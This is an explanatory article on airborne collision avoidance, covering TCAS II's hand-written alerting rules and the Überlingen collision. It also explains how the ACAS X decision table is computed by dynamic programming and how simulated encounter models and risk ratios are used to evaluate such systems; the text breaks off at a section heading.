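# ACAS X: the international standardization of a computed collision avoidance system and the verification of its neural-network version

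## Aircraft collision avoidance and who sets its standards

An airborne collision avoidance system (ACAS) warns pilots of nearby traffic and, if a collision seems imminent, tells them to climb, descend or level off. It works independently of air traffic control. Airliners have carried TCAS II, the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System, since the early 1990s. It bases its advice on rules that engineers wrote by hand. ACAS X, a newer family of systems meant to succeed TCAS II, uses a table of numbers that a computer calculates in advance. Researchers have compressed an early table for unmanned aircraft into small neural networks, which have become a standard test for methods of proving properties of learned controllers.

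Air traffic controllers normally keep aircraft apart, and an airborne collision avoidance system (ACAS) is a last resort for when that fails. Airlines and authorities began looking for such a device after two airliners collided over the Grand Canyon in 1956, killing 128 people. Prototypes of the late 1960s and early 1970s raised too many false alarms in busy airspace. After a collision over San Diego in 1978, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) chose the design that became TCAS II, which uses the transponders aircraft already carry for ground radar. A collision over Cerritos, California, in 1986 led Congress to make TCAS II compulsory, and worldwide carriage followed from 2003. At least 25,000 aircraft now have it, according to the *ACAS Guide* (2025) from EUROCONTROL, the European air traffic management organisation.

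### What the pilots hear

TCAS II sends out radio interrogations, and the transponders of other aircraft reply. It calculates the distance to each aircraft from the delay of the reply, which usually also contains the altitude. A directional antenna measures the bearing, with an error that is typically within 5 degrees but can exceed 30. This is too imprecise for advising left or right turns, so TCAS II gives only vertical advice. It cannot detect an aircraft without a working transponder.

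By convention the aircraft carrying the system is the ownship, and the other aircraft is the intruder. A traffic advisory (TA), spoken as "Traffic, traffic", points out an intruder so that the crew can look for it and get ready. Pilots must not manoeuvre on a TA alone. A resolution advisory (RA) is an instruction such as "Climb, climb", and it typically comes 15 to 35 seconds before the two aircraft are closest. The crew should respond within 5 seconds, even if a controller has just told them to do something else. (Stall and terrain warnings take precedence, and close to the ground the system suppresses RAs altogether.)

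If both aircraft have the system, their advice must be compatible. The first to declare a threat picks a direction and transmits a restriction to the other, such as "do not pass above". The second must choose the opposite direction. Occasionally both pick the same direction at the same moment, and the aircraft with the higher transponder address reverses its choice. EUROCONTROL calls the term "coordination" slightly misleading because the aircraft don't negotiate. In about 80% of the encounters with TCAS-equipped aircraft that EUROCONTROL monitored, only one of the pair received an RA, so there was nothing to coordinate.

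### How TCAS II decides

In 1956 John Morrel, a scientist at Bendix Aviation, proposed basing the alarm on time instead of distance, because a fast jet five miles away is more urgent than a light aircraft at the same distance. Dividing the range by the closing speed gives tau, an estimate of the time left until closest approach. TCAS II compares tau with a fixed limit about once a second.

Plain tau fails when one aircraft creeps up on another. At a closing speed of 20 knots, a 25-second limit would allow the intruder to within about 840 feet before anything happened. The designers therefore used a modified formula,

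(r − D²/r) / v

where r is the range, v the closing speed and D a set distance known as DMOD. At long range the correction is negligible. In the slow overtake, with D at 0.55 nautical miles, the alert comes at about 0.6 nautical miles.

An altitude test must also pass in the same one-second cycle as this range test. It passes if the aircraft are already within a set vertical distance of each other, or if their present climb and descent rates will bring them to the same altitude within a time limit. A filter then drops the RA when the system can reliably determine that the aircraft will pass well clear of each other horizontally.

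All these limits depend on altitude. TCAS II divides the air into bands, called sensitivity levels, and warns earlier in the higher ones. The main values, which the FAA sets out in its booklet *Introduction to TCAS II Version 7.1* (2011), are these:

| Ownship altitude (feet) | TA time limit (s) | RA time limit (s) | RA distance D (nautical miles) | RA altitude threshold (feet) | Vertical gap the RA aims for (feet) |
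|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000–2,350 above ground | 25 | 15 | 0.20 | 600 | 300 |
| 2,350–5,000 | 30 | 20 | 0.35 | 600 | 300 |
| 5,000–10,000 | 40 | 25 | 0.55 | 600 | 350 |
| 10,000–20,000 | 45 | 30 | 0.80 | 600 | 400 |
| 20,000–42,000 | 48 | 35 | 1.10 | 700 | 600 |
| Above 42,000 | 48 | 35 | 1.10 | 800 | 700 |

For example, an aircraft is flying level at 8,000 feet and 240 knots. An intruder with an ordinary transponder and no TCAS is flying straight towards it at the same speed, 200 feet higher. They close at 480 knots, or a nautical mile every 7.5 seconds. The vertical gap is already under 600 feet, so only the range test matters. The first aircraft's TCAS issues the TA at about 5.4 nautical miles, 41 seconds before the aircraft would pass, and the RA at about 3.4 nautical miles, with 26 seconds left.

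Next the logic chooses a direction. It projects a climb and a descent, assuming that the pilot takes 5 seconds to react and then makes a quarter-g manoeuvre to a vertical speed of 1,500 feet per minute. In 26 seconds that moves the aircraft about 480 feet. A descent would leave about 680 feet between the two aircraft, while a climb would take the ownship through the intruder's altitude and leave only 280, so the logic selects a descent. It also uses the mildest instruction that provides enough separation. Merely forbidding a climb would leave the gap at 200 feet, short of the 350 required in this band, so the crew hears "Descend, descend".

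The method's weakness is that it projects present motion in a straight line. Suppose an aircraft is climbing at 3,000 feet per minute and is cleared to stop 1,000 feet below another. TCAS II has no access to the clearance or the autopilot settings. If the aircraft is still climbing at that rate 1,250 feet below the other, the projected time to the same altitude is 25 seconds and an RA can follow, although both crews are doing what the controller asked. This is common, since most RAs occur in the last 2,000 feet before an aircraft levels off. In more than two-thirds of RAs in Europe, the aircraft still have their required separation when the alert sounds. The FAA noted in slides for a 2024 ICAO meeting that an RA does not necessarily indicate a near mid-air collision.

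### Überlingen and the long road to version 7.1

On 1 July 2002 a Tupolev 154 and a Boeing 757 were converging near Überlingen in southern Germany. Both carried TCAS II version 7.0. The Tupolev's system correctly issued an RA to climb, and the Boeing's an RA to descend. But the controller, who did not know about the RAs, had told the Tupolev crew to descend, and they obeyed him. The Boeing crew followed their RA. Both aircraft descended and collided, killing 71 people.

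Version 7.0 could reverse an RA that was not working, but it did not do so when two aircraft converging in altitude stayed within 100 feet of each other vertically, as happens when both descend side by side. A near-collision over Yaizu, Japan, seventeen months before the Überlingen accident had involved the same kind of vertical chase. Espindle, Griffith and Kuchar (2009) recount in *Safety Analysis of Upgrading to TCAS Version 7.1* that European analysts had found the flaw by modelling in early 2000, before either event. They write that a reversal at Überlingen "might have prompted action to avoid the accident". The Tupolev crew had already disregarded one RA, but the Boeing crew were following theirs, which a reversal would have changed to a climb.

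The corrected standard, version 7.1, came out in June 2008, eight years after the flaw was discovered. Europe required it on new aircraft from March 2012 and on all aircraft covered by its mandate from December 2015, more than thirteen years after the Überlingen collision. In the five years after the collision, observers recorded eight more occurrences of the same kind in European airspace.

The rules themselves were part of the difficulty. The FAA booklet describes the logic as having "numerous special conditions spread throughout the functions", and the repair added more. In encounters where both aircraft have the system, the new reversal works only if at least 10 seconds have passed since the first RA and at least 4 remain before closest approach. A new condition can cause problems in encounters that the old rules handled well, so each change needs new simulations. Version 7.1 went through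 at least four major safety studies. In an unrelated correction, it also changed the announcement "Adjust vertical speed, adjust" to "Level off, level off", because some pilots had responded to the old wording by increasing their vertical speed when they should have reduced it.

The rest of the delay came mostly from the time committees needed to agree on a standard, manufacturers to build to it, and airlines to refit their fleets. A computed table can make the logic easier to redesign, but it doesn't shorten these steps.

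### Near mid-air collisions and the risk ratio

Actual collisions are too rare to count, so safety studies use a substitute. A near mid-air collision (NMAC) occurs when two aircraft are within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically at the same moment. The usual score for a collision avoidance system is the risk ratio:

risk ratio = probability of an NMAC with the system / probability of an NMAC without it

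A ratio of 0 would mean that the system prevents every NMAC, and a ratio of 1 would mean that it does not change how many occur. A single ratio does not distinguish NMACs that the system failed to prevent from those it caused by moving an aircraft that would otherwise have passed safely.

Whether pilots follow their RAs affects the risk of an NMAC far more than most refinements of the logic do. Espindle and colleagues simulated 500,000 encounters drawn from an encounter model, a statistical description of how aircraft in recorded US traffic come near each other. Without TCAS, about 3 encounters in 1,000 ended in an NMAC. With version 7.0 on both aircraft, the risk ratio was 1.61% if both crews obeyed their RAs and 9.85% if one crew did not respond. In a million encounters, that is about 3,000 NMACs without TCAS, 48 if both crews obey and 300 if only one does.

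Version 7.1 reduced the two ratios to 1.59% and 9.61%. On the same scale, repairing a flaw implicated in 71 deaths removes about seven of the 300. The risk ratio averages over all encounters in the encounter model, so a dangerous but unusual geometry barely affects it.

### The ACAS X family

The FAA began funding ACAS X in 2009. In 2012 RTCA, the American standards body for avionics, concluded that TCAS II was not flexible enough for future needs and recommended a successor with fewer unnecessary RAs. It also wanted the successor to use ADS-B, a radio service by which aircraft broadcast their satellite-derived position. (Receiving those broadcasts on board is called "ADS-B In".) The family has five main members:

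- ACAS Xa, for large aircraft, is the direct successor to TCAS II and gives the same kind of vertical advice.
- ACAS Xo is an optional addition to Xa for special operations, such as approaches to closely spaced parallel runways, where the ordinary logic would raise too many alarms.
- ACAS Xu is for unmanned aircraft and can advise turns as well as climbs and descents.
- ACAS sXu is for small drones, with a wingspan under 50 feet.
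- ACAS Xr is for helicopters and other rotorcraft, and was still under development in January 2026, when Wagner (2026) briefed the US accident investigation board on a collision between an airliner and an Army helicopter.

### Who decides what

Four kinds of decision stand between a piece of collision avoidance logic and a cockpit, and different bodies make them.

The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the United Nations agency for aviation, adopts Standards and Recommended Practices (SARPs) and publishes them as annexes to the Chicago Convention. The SARPs for collision avoidance, in Annex 10, Volume IV, specify what a system must do and how it must interact with other systems, so that aircraft from different countries can coordinate. They do not contain the full logic, for which ICAO's *Proposals for the amendment of Annex 10, Volume IV* (2020), the draft that brought ACAS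 X into the annex, refers readers to documents by RTCA and its European counterpart, EUROCAE.

RTCA and EUROCAE are non-profit organisations whose committees write the minimum operational performance standards (MOPS), which specify the algorithms in detail. Four manufacturers, all American, sell TCAS II, and their systems have the same collision avoidance logic because they are built to the same MOPS. A mistake in the MOPS therefore affects every aircraft that uses them, and correcting it has to start with the MOPS. RTCA and EUROCAE jointly wrote the MOPS for TCAS II, Xa, Xo and Xu, but sXu has only an RTCA document.

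National or regional authorities approve equipment. The FAA does this through Technical Standard Orders, which give the MOPS legal effect in the United States, and authorities elsewhere have often relied on FAA documents or adapted them. In Europe, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) is responsible for approval.

Each jurisdiction decides what an aircraft must carry, subject to the minimum that ICAO sets. The European Union (2025) requires version 7.1 or ACAS Xa on turbine-powered aeroplanes that weigh more than 5,700 kilograms or may carry more than 19 passengers. The same regulation incorporates Annex 10, Volume IV into a related European rule, with all amendments up to No 91, which admitted ACAS Xa. The United States sets higher thresholds, at more than 30 seats or 33,000 pounds. It also still allows some aircraft to use version 6.04a, which dates from 1993 and never met the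 ICAO standards, outside the high-altitude airspace where traffic flies with reduced vertical separation.

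## How the ACAS X decision table is computed

To produce the ACAS X table, engineers specify how aircraft and pilots are likely to behave in a close encounter and how bad each outcome would be. A computer then calculates, for every situation in the model, how bad the outcome of each advisory would be on average. Kochenderfer, Chryssanthacopoulos and colleagues (2010) proposed the method at MIT Lincoln Laboratory in *Model-Based Optimization of Airborne Collision Avoidance Logic*. Kochenderfer and Chryssanthacopoulos (2011) relaxed many of the first version's assumptions and set out the calculation in full in *Robust Airborne Collision Avoidance through Dynamic Programming*.

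The Lincoln Laboratory method considers every path in the model and weights each by its probability. The straight-line projection in TCAS II covers only the most likely path. A system that planned for the worst the intruder could do would sound constant alarms, because almost any nearby aircraft could turn into a threat, and pilots would stop obeying them.

### The problem as a Markov decision process

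A Markov decision process is a mathematical model of a series of choices whose results are partly random. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probability T(s, a, s′) that action a in state s leads to state s′, and the cost C(s, a) of taking action a in state s. "Markov" means that the probabilities depend only on the present state and action, so the state must include everything from the past that affects what happens next. A policy is a rule that gives an action for every state. Solving the process means finding the policy with the lowest expected total cost, where "expected" means averaged over all possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities.

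The simplest version in the 2011 report has a single intruder that approaches head-on at constant speed, has no collision avoidance system and never turns. Five variables describe the state:

| Variable | Meaning | Values in the grid |
|---|---|---|
| h | Intruder's altitude relative to the ownship | −1,000 to 1,000 feet, in steps of 100 |
| ḣ₀ | Ownship's vertical speed | −2,500 to 2,500 feet per minute, in steps of 250 |
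| ḣ₁ | Intruder's vertical speed | The same |
| τ | Time until the aircraft meet horizontally | 0 to 40 seconds, in steps of 1 |
| s_RA | The RA in force and the seconds until the pilot responds to it | 23 possibilities |

Multiplying these out gives about 8.7 million states. The model needs the last variable to satisfy the Markov condition. A pilot who heard "Climb, climb" four seconds ago is about to act, so that situation needs a different state from one in which the pilot has heard nothing.

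The actions are the RAs, plus the option of issuing none. A first RA is an instruction to climb or descend at 1,500 feet per minute or more, and the modelled pilot starts a quarter-g manoeuvre exactly five seconds later. After that, the system can end the RA, strengthen it to 2,500 feet per minute or reverse its direction. The pilot responds to a change after three seconds, with a manoeuvre of a third of a g. This early version left out milder instructions, such as "do not climb", that later versions include.

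Whenever a pilot is not carrying out an RA, the model changes the aircraft's vertical speed at random. Each second it draws an acceleration from a bell curve centred on zero, with a standard deviation of 3 feet per second squared. The program approximates this with five cases. Neither aircraft accelerates in the first case, which has a weight of 1/3. In the other four, which have a weight of 1/6 each, one of the two aircraft accelerates up or down. The resulting state usually falls between grid points, so the program divides its probability among the surrounding points, giving more to nearer ones.

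The costs in this version were:

| Event | Cost |
|---|---|
| NMAC (within 100 feet vertically when τ reaches 0) | 1 |
| First RA | 0.01 |
| Reversal of an RA | 0.01 |
| Strengthening of an RA | 0.009 |
| Each second without an RA | −0.0001 |

The negative cost in the last row is a small reward for ending an RA once the danger is over. These values make an NMAC as bad as 100 alerts, so an RA is worth issuing when it lowers the probability of an NMAC by more than about one percentage point. Kochenderfer and Chryssanthacopoulos wrote that they chose the values "somewhat arbitrarily".

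### Working backwards from the moment of collision

The calculation starts at the end. When no time is left, the cost of each state is obvious: 1 if the aircraft are within 100 feet of each other vertically, and 0 otherwise. Call this J₀(s). The cost with k seconds left then follows from the cost with k − 1 seconds left:

Jₖ(s, a) = C(s, a) + Σ T(s, a, s′) × Jₖ₋₁(s′)

Jₖ(s) = the lowest Jₖ(s, a) among the available actions a

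The sum runs over all possible next states s′. The equation is called the Bellman equation, after the mathematician Richard Bellman. The first line adds the immediate cost of an action to the average cost of the states it may lead to, assuming the best choices from then on. The second line gives the action with the lowest cost. Filling in the whole table this way, one second at a time, is called dynamic programming. The finished decision table holds the values Jₖ(s, a).

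The calculation can be done by hand for a small invented example. Two aircraft are either level with each other or vertically separated, and every ten seconds the system can wait, advise a climb or advise a descent. An advisory carries a penalty of 0.01. Being level when the aircraft meet is an NMAC and carries a penalty of 1. If the system waits, level aircraft have a 0.5 probability of still being level ten seconds later, and separated aircraft have a 0.004 probability of becoming level. An advisory separates level aircraft with a probability of 0.99. Separated aircraft stay separated if the advisory is to move further away, and become level if it is to move closer.

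With ten seconds left and the aircraft level, the expected penalty for waiting is 0.5. An advisory carries a penalty of 0.01 plus a 0.01 probability of failure, for a total of 0.02, so the system should alert. If the aircraft are apart, the expected penalty for waiting is only 0.004, less than the 0.01 penalty for issuing an advisory.

Now go back to twenty seconds, with the aircraft level. If the system waits, they will be level half the time, at a cost of 0.02, and apart half the time, at a cost of 0.004:

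waiting: 0.5 × 0.02 + 0.5 × 0.004 = 0.0120

advising now: 0.01 + 0.01 × 0.02 + 0.99 × 0.004 = 0.0142

Waiting is cheaper, even though the aircraft are on course to collide. Half the time the problem goes away without an alert, and if it doesn't, an advisory ten seconds later will still almost certainly work. One more step back gives the full table, with the cheapest advisory in each case:

| Time left | Level: wait | Level: advise | Apart: wait | Apart: advise |
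|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 s | 0.5000 | 0.0200 | 0.0040 | 0.0100 |
| 20 s | 0.0120 | 0.0142 | 0.0041 | 0.0140 |
| 30 s | 0.0080 | 0.0141 | 0.0041 | 0.0141 |

The answer depends heavily on the assumptions. If an advisory separated level aircraft only 95% of the time, the penalty at twenty seconds would be 0.032 for waiting and 0.0168 for advising, so the system should alert immediately.

The full-sized table also contains this kind of waiting. In *Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System*, Kochenderfer, Holland and Chryssanthacopoulos (2012) plotted the best action against relative altitude and time left. They found a notch in the alerting region where the system does not yet alert, because the aircraft are at almost the same altitude but still some way apart. Waiting shows whether the intruder will end up above or below, and avoids committing the crew to a direction that the system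 later has to reverse. They write that the notch surprised many people who had worked on TCAS for years, since TCAS II never delays an alert for this reason.

Other features of the plots follow from the model's assumptions. In the simple version, the system never issues a first RA in the last five seconds, because the modeled pilot always takes five seconds to respond and an alert that late would add a penalty of 0.01 and achieve nothing. Real pilots sometimes react faster, and when the designers included this in the model, the system also issued alerts later. Julian, Kochenderfer and colleagues (2019), in *Verifying Aircraft Collision Avoidance Neural Networks Through Linear Approximations of Safe Regions*, found the same effect in a simplified open-source system based on an early ACAS Xa prototype. Their table tended to recommend no alert when an NMAC was imminent and unavoidable, so throughout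 the last six seconds they used the advice it gave at six seconds.

Producing the table takes little computation by modern standards. The 2011 table took less than a minute on one processor core and filled 263 megabytes. The version that Kochenderfer and colleagues described in 2012 took about ten minutes, although there are more possible paths through it than particles in the universe. The Bellman equation makes this possible because the calculation for each state uses only the results for the following second, however many paths lead on from there.

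### Aircraft that turn

In most real encounters the aircraft are not head-on, and if either may turn, the time until they meet is itself uncertain. Adding horizontal positions and speeds to the grid would have produced a table of more than a terabyte. Kochenderfer and Chryssanthacopoulos avoided this by splitting the problem, on the assumption that climbing or descending does not affect how the aircraft move horizontally. (The assumption would not hold for the turns that ACAS Xu advises.)

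One table gives the expected cost of each advisory for each number of seconds left. A second table covers about 730,000 horizontal situations and gives the probability Dₖ that the intruder will first come within 500 feet horizontally in k seconds. In flight the software combines the two:

expected cost of a = Σ Dₖ × Jₖ(s, a)

A further term accounts for the chance that the intruder will not come that close within the 40 seconds the model covers. Waiting scores better when the intruder will probably pass well to one side, which serves the same purpose as the separate filter in TCAS II. Together the tables take up about 500 megabytes.

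The split caused a problem for aircraft on nearly parallel courses, which can stay within 500 feet of each other horizontally for many seconds. The original calculation stopped as soon as they came that close. The designers added five more one-second steps at the end so the system could still alert after that point.

### What happens in flight

Nobody on board knows the exact state. In the 2011 simulations the measured distance had a typical error of 50 feet and the bearing one of 10 degrees, and the intruder reported its altitude in steps of 25 feet. Once a second a program called a tracker combines the new measurements with the earlier ones and produces a set of possible states, each with a weight b(s). The weights add up to 1. For each advisory the software looks up the cost in every one of these states, interpolating between grid points, and takes the weighted average:

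expected cost of a = Σ b(s) × J(s, a)

The system chooses the advisory with the lowest average cost. Suppose that in the invented example, with ten seconds left, the tracker gives an 80% probability that the intruder is above and 20% that it is level. A system that considered only the more likely state would wait. But the average cost of waiting is 0.8 × 0.004 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.103, while that of descending is 0.8 × 0.01 + 0.2 × 0.02 = 0.012, so descending is the better choice.

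The expected costs of different actions can be close. In a head-on encounter that Kochenderfer and Chryssanthacopoulos simulated, the system issued its first RA when the expected cost was 0.012 for a descent, 0.013 for no RA and 0.020 for a climb. The difference of 0.001 between a descent and no RA was a tenth of the cost of an alert.

This averaging is an approximation. The exact problem, a partially observable Markov decision process, is generally too hard to solve, so the designers assumed that all uncertainty disappears after the next second. The approximation fails in problems where an action is worth taking for the information it brings, but the designers expected it to do little harm here because an RA reveals little about where the intruder is.

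The pilot's response is uncertain too. *Collision Avoidance System Optimization with Probabilistic Pilot Response Models*, by Chryssanthacopoulos and Kochenderfer, acknowledges that safety can suffer when pilots depart from the model's fixed response. In its newer pilot models, the crew has a 1/6 probability each second of starting to follow a first RA. The software compares the ownship's actual vertical speed with the model's prediction and updates the probability that the crew is responding. The 2011 versions did not include crews that do the opposite of their RA, as the Tupolev crew did at Überlingen. A separate rule in the ICAO standards covers that case by requiring the equipment to monitor the ownship's vertical speed and stop assuming compliance if it detects none.

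The crew does not always receive the best-scoring advisory in the table, because two equipped aircraft have to coordinate. In theory, the best solution is to compute one table for both aircraft together, from which each reads its own advisory. Kochenderfer and Chryssanthacopoulos tried this, and with realistic sensor errors it led to about twelve times as many NMACs as TCAS did, because the two aircraft could disagree about which was higher. A cruder method worked much better, in which each aircraft uses the table for an intruder that does not react, and the one with the higher transponder address must choose its best-scoring advisory from those compatible with the other's. This method needs coordination messages, and ACAS Xa kept those of TCAS II.

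Other limits depend on factors outside the table, such as height above the ground. The software adds penalties for these in flight, and a high enough penalty rules out an advisory. Near the ground, ACAS X first excludes stronger descents, then all descents and finally every RA.

When there are several intruders, the software calculates a set of costs for each and must combine them. Adding them up counts the cost of alerting once per intruder, which delays the alert in the encounters where an early one may matter most. One alternative in the 2011 report takes, for each advisory, the highest cost against any single intruder and chooses the advisory for which this figure is lowest. This avoids the double counting but can send the ownship between two intruders.

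### What the engineers decide

The computer finds the action with the lowest penalty for a given model and set of penalties. People chose the state variables, the permitted advisories, the models of aircraft and pilots, and the penalties, and revised them many times. *Optimizing the Next Generation Collision Avoidance System for Safe, Suitable, and Acceptable* (Holland, Kochenderfer and Olson, 2013) describes nine versions of the ACAS Xa logic produced in fifteen months.

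In each round, the team ran a new table on millions of artificial encounters and on recordings of more than 100,000 real ones, and compared the results with those of TCAS. Specialists also reviewed hundreds of encounters by hand. They listed what they disliked in order of importance, and the engineers looked for penalties to change or add.

The first version produced nearly five times as many reversals as TCAS. In one encounter it reversed its RA ten times in 21 seconds and still failed to resolve the conflict. The engineers raised the penalty for a reversal and made the penalty for a second one infinite. By the ninth version, the system produced about two-thirds fewer reversals than TCAS.

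Early versions also alerted less often than TCAS but issued more instructions to climb or descend, which disrupt traffic more than an instruction to level off. The team therefore added a penalty that grows with the difference between the aircraft's current vertical speed and the one the RA requires. This replaced many climbs and descents with milder instructions. Because the final version issued the milder instruction first, it strengthened its RAs 6% more often than TCAS.

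An infinite cost on a second reversal is effectively a hand-written rule. ACAS X, like TCAS II, relies on expert judgement about what pilots will accept, but its engineers express that judgement as costs. When they change a cost, the calculation automatically accounts for the change in every state. Holland and colleagues contrast their fifteen months of work with the nearly six years it took to make a small number of changes for TCAS II version 7.1. This comparison somewhat overstates the advantage of ACAS X, because the six years included formal validation, while the fifteen months produced only a prototype for a flight test.

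The numbers in the table are hard for people to interpret, so the team relied on plots of the preferred action to see the effect of a change. One plot compares TCAS and ACAS X when both aircraft fly level, 500 feet apart vertically, which is a common and legal separation in the United States. TCAS always alerts in that situation, and the tuned ACAS X does not.

The ACAS X table is computed before installation and does not learn in service. MGHPCC's *ACAS X*, a page from a computing centre in Massachusetts, describes the family as using machine learning, which could suggest that the system adapts in flight. Every aircraft with the same version has the same numbers until someone installs a new table. As the tracker's estimates change from second to second, the system looks up different entries in this fixed table of costs. Kochenderfer and colleagues count this as an advantage for certification,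 because authorities can approve one standard table and manufacturers have little code of their own to write.

### Optimal for which world?

Lincoln Laboratory makes the mathematical claim that the method gives the lowest possible alert rate for a chosen level of safety, provided the model is correct. The model assumes that pilots' accelerations are drawn at random from a bell curve. Real pilots do not fly this way, so a table that is optimal in the model might work poorly for real aircraft. Even within the model, the system used in flight is only approximately optimal, because of the grid, the split between vertical and horizontal motion, and the shortcut for uncertain states.

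Kochenderfer and Chryssanthacopoulos tested tables under conditions that differed from those assumed in computing them. They optimized one table for random accelerations of 8 feet per second squared, then varied the actual figure from 0 to 15. The table performed worse away from the assumed value but outperformed TCAS across the whole range. They then used a model built from nine months of radar recordings, in which aircraft movements have quite different statistics. In 10,000 deliberately dangerous encounters from this model, a table with an alert cost of 0.01 allowed about 9 NMACs, compared with 113 for TCAS, while issuing almost the same number of alerts.

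They also changed the optimization itself. Instead of one motion model the program takes several, and for each action it uses the model that gives the highest cost:

Jₖ(s) = min over a of max over i of [C(s, a) + Σ Tᵢ(s, a, s′) × Jₖ₋₁(s′)]

With three levels of random acceleration, this reduced near mid-air collisions (NMACs) to about 3 in 10,000, while the share of encounters with an alert rose from 93% to 96%.

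These results are good evidence that the method does not depend on getting the accelerations exactly right. They are weaker evidence about situations the designers left out, because the test worlds came from the same laboratory. For example, the designers did not model approaches to parallel runways because they judged that these carry little risk unless someone makes a mistake. The version that Kochenderfer and colleagues tested in 2012 issued 38% more RAs on such approaches than TCAS did. The omission caused unnecessary alarms, and ACAS Xo addressed it with a separate table for these approaches.

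The costs cannbe estimated from recorded air traffic, which does not show how many false alarms are worth accepting to prevent one NMAC. The designers therefore recompute the table with alert costs from 0 to 1 and plot safety against the number of alerts. A committee can then set the safety it requires and read the lowest alert rate off the curve, or set a tolerable alert rate and read off the safety. In the 2011 report, the alert cost varies between 0.001 and 0.1 across experiments. Kochenderfer and Chryssanthacopoulos left the final choice to discussion among the specialists who develop TCAS.

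## Evidence from simulated encounters and flight tests

Dangerous encounters are too rare for recorded traffic alone to show how well a collision avoidance system works. EUROCONTROL's *European Airborne Collision Avoidance System (ACAS) Xa Change Proposal (CP)1 validation report* (2022) used more than 12 million flight hours of radar data from nine countries, which contained only 86 encounters in which the aircraft came very close (near airports, within half a nautical mile horizontally and 400 feet vertically). Most of the evidence for ACAS Xa therefore comes from simulations of artificial encounters. Flight tests mainly check that the equipment works in a real aircraft.

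### Building an encounter model

Encounter models are built from radar recordings. Lincoln Laboratory's US model uses nine months of recordings from 2007 and 2008, covering about 24 million flight hours. A filter that roughly imitates TCAS's alerting rules extracted 393,077 encounters from these recordings. Espindle and colleagues were the first to use the model in a safety study of TCAS.

The engineers then measure each encounter and fit a probability distribution to the measurements. Katz, Moss and colleagues (2025), in *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, stress that the distribution must cover all the variables together. Aircraft at higher altitudes tend to fly faster, so a model that drew altitude and speed separately would produce unrealistic flights. A Bayesian network represents these relationships with a diagram showing which variables depend directly on which others, and a table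 of probabilities for each variable. To generate an encounter, the program might draw an altitude from one table and then a speed from the probabilities for that altitude. It continues until it has two complete flight paths, each about a minute long. Earlier models allowed each aircraft one manoeuvre per encounter, but the US model allows an aircraft to change its climb or turn rate at any moment.

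EUROCONTROL adapted this model to European traffic from 2015 and 2016 and called the result CREME. Many of the recorded aircraft already had TCAS, so some of the flight paths included responses to RAs. Where the radar had also recorded the RA, the analysts removed its effect to recover the path the aircraft would have flown without it.

The analysts also had to make the encounters more dangerous, because most aircraft in real traffic pass well clear of each other horizontally. They took 22,876 encounters that came within half a nautical mile and assumed that only chance had kept the aircraft from coming closer. They then generated encounters with the same statistics, but with a horizontal miss distance always below 500 feet. TCAS II and ACAS Xa give only vertical advice, which hardly changes this distance, so the vertical gap decides whether an NMAC occurs. Many of the generated encounters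 start with a safe vertical gap, to test whether the system itself causes NMACs.

### From encounters to a risk ratio

Each encounter runs several times, once with no collision avoidance system and once with each system under test. Every simulated second, the software receives the positions of the aircraft and may issue an RA. If it does, a modelled pilot changes the flight path. ICAO's standard pilot model responds to a first RA after 5 seconds, as TCAS II assumes, and to a second after 2.5 seconds.

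Altimeters have errors, so the true vertical gap may differ from the reported one. For each encounter, the program therefore calculates a probability that the true gap was below 100 feet. Estimating an average by random sampling in this way is known as the Monte Carlo method. The estimate of the risk ratio is

R = Σ aᵢ / Σ wᵢ

where aᵢ is the probability of an NMAC in encounter i with the system and wᵢ the probability without it.

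Engineers also split the risk ratio into unresolved risk, from NMACs that would have happened anyway, and induced risk, from those that the system caused. Espindle and colleagues found that with TCAS II version 7.1 on both aircraft, unresolved risk was 1.28% and induced risk was 0.31% when both crews obeyed their RAs. When one crew ignored its RAs, the figures rose to 5.34% and 4.27%, so TCAS caused nearly half of the remaining NMACs.

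### How many encounters are enough?

Suppose that a new system really does reduce NMACs by 20% compared with TCAS II. In a million encounters from the US model, TCAS leaves about 48 NMACs if both crews obey, so the new system would leave about 38. But such counts vary by chance from one batch of encounters to the next, with a standard deviation of roughly the square root of the count. For the difference between two separate batches, the standard deviation is

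√(48 + 38.4) ≈ 9.3

The expected difference is 9.6, just over one standard deviation. If the two systems were equally good, the new one would appear at least this much better about one time in six.

EUROCONTROL aimed for 95% confidence, which requires a difference of 1.645 standard deviations. The expected difference grows in proportion to the number of encounters, while the noise grows only with its square root. The number needed is therefore

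N = 1 million × (1.645 × 9.3 / 9.6)² ≈ 2.5 million

Even with 2.5 million encounters, the test would detect a real 20% reduction only half the time, because the observed difference is as likely to fall below its expected value as above it. Raising that chance to 80% increases the factor from 1.645 to 2.49 and requires about 5.8 million encounters for each system.

Running both systems on the same encounters reduces the number needed. If, in a million encounters, 30 NMACs occur with both systems, 18 only with TCAS and about 8 only with the new system, the 30 shared ones cancel out of the difference between the two counts, and the noise in that difference falls to about √(18 + 8) ≈ 5.1. The number of encounters needed then falls from 5.8 million to about 1.8 million. Espindle and colleagues also used importance sampling, in which the program draws dangerous encounters more often than they really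 occur and gives each one less weight in the average.

EUROCONTROL calculated that it would take about 420 million simulated encounters to confirm a 40% improvement above 30,000 feet when both aircraft have a system, because almost no NMACs remain in that case. It instead stopped at about 2,000 NMACs without a system, equivalent to more than 1,000 years of European traffic. It considered this enough to measure a risk ratio to within about 0.1 percentage points, and judged that the model's other uncertainties made greater precision pointless.

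### The same system in different traffic

The size of those other uncertainties is visible in the results for TCAS II version 7.1, whose logic is the same everywhere:

| Encounter model | Risk ratio if both crews obey | Risk ratio if one crew ignores its RAs |
|---|---|---|
| Older European model | 2.0% | 20.2% |
| US model of 2008 | 1.59% | 9.61% |
| CREME (2022) | Below 0.2% | 3.9% |

Espindle and colleagues attribute part of the difference between the first two models to level flight, which is more common in the US encounters (60% to 75% of aircraft) than in the older European ones (35% to 55%). TCAS estimates an intruder's altitude less accurately when the intruder climbs or descends. Against intruders without TCAS, version 7.0 had a risk ratio of 10.81% if they flew level and 16.10% if they did not. The studies also differ in technical details, so traffic may not account for the whole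 range. But the fivefold difference between models is much larger than any claimed difference between TCAS II and ACAS Xa, so a risk ratio is mainly useful for comparing two systems in the same model.

### The 20% figure

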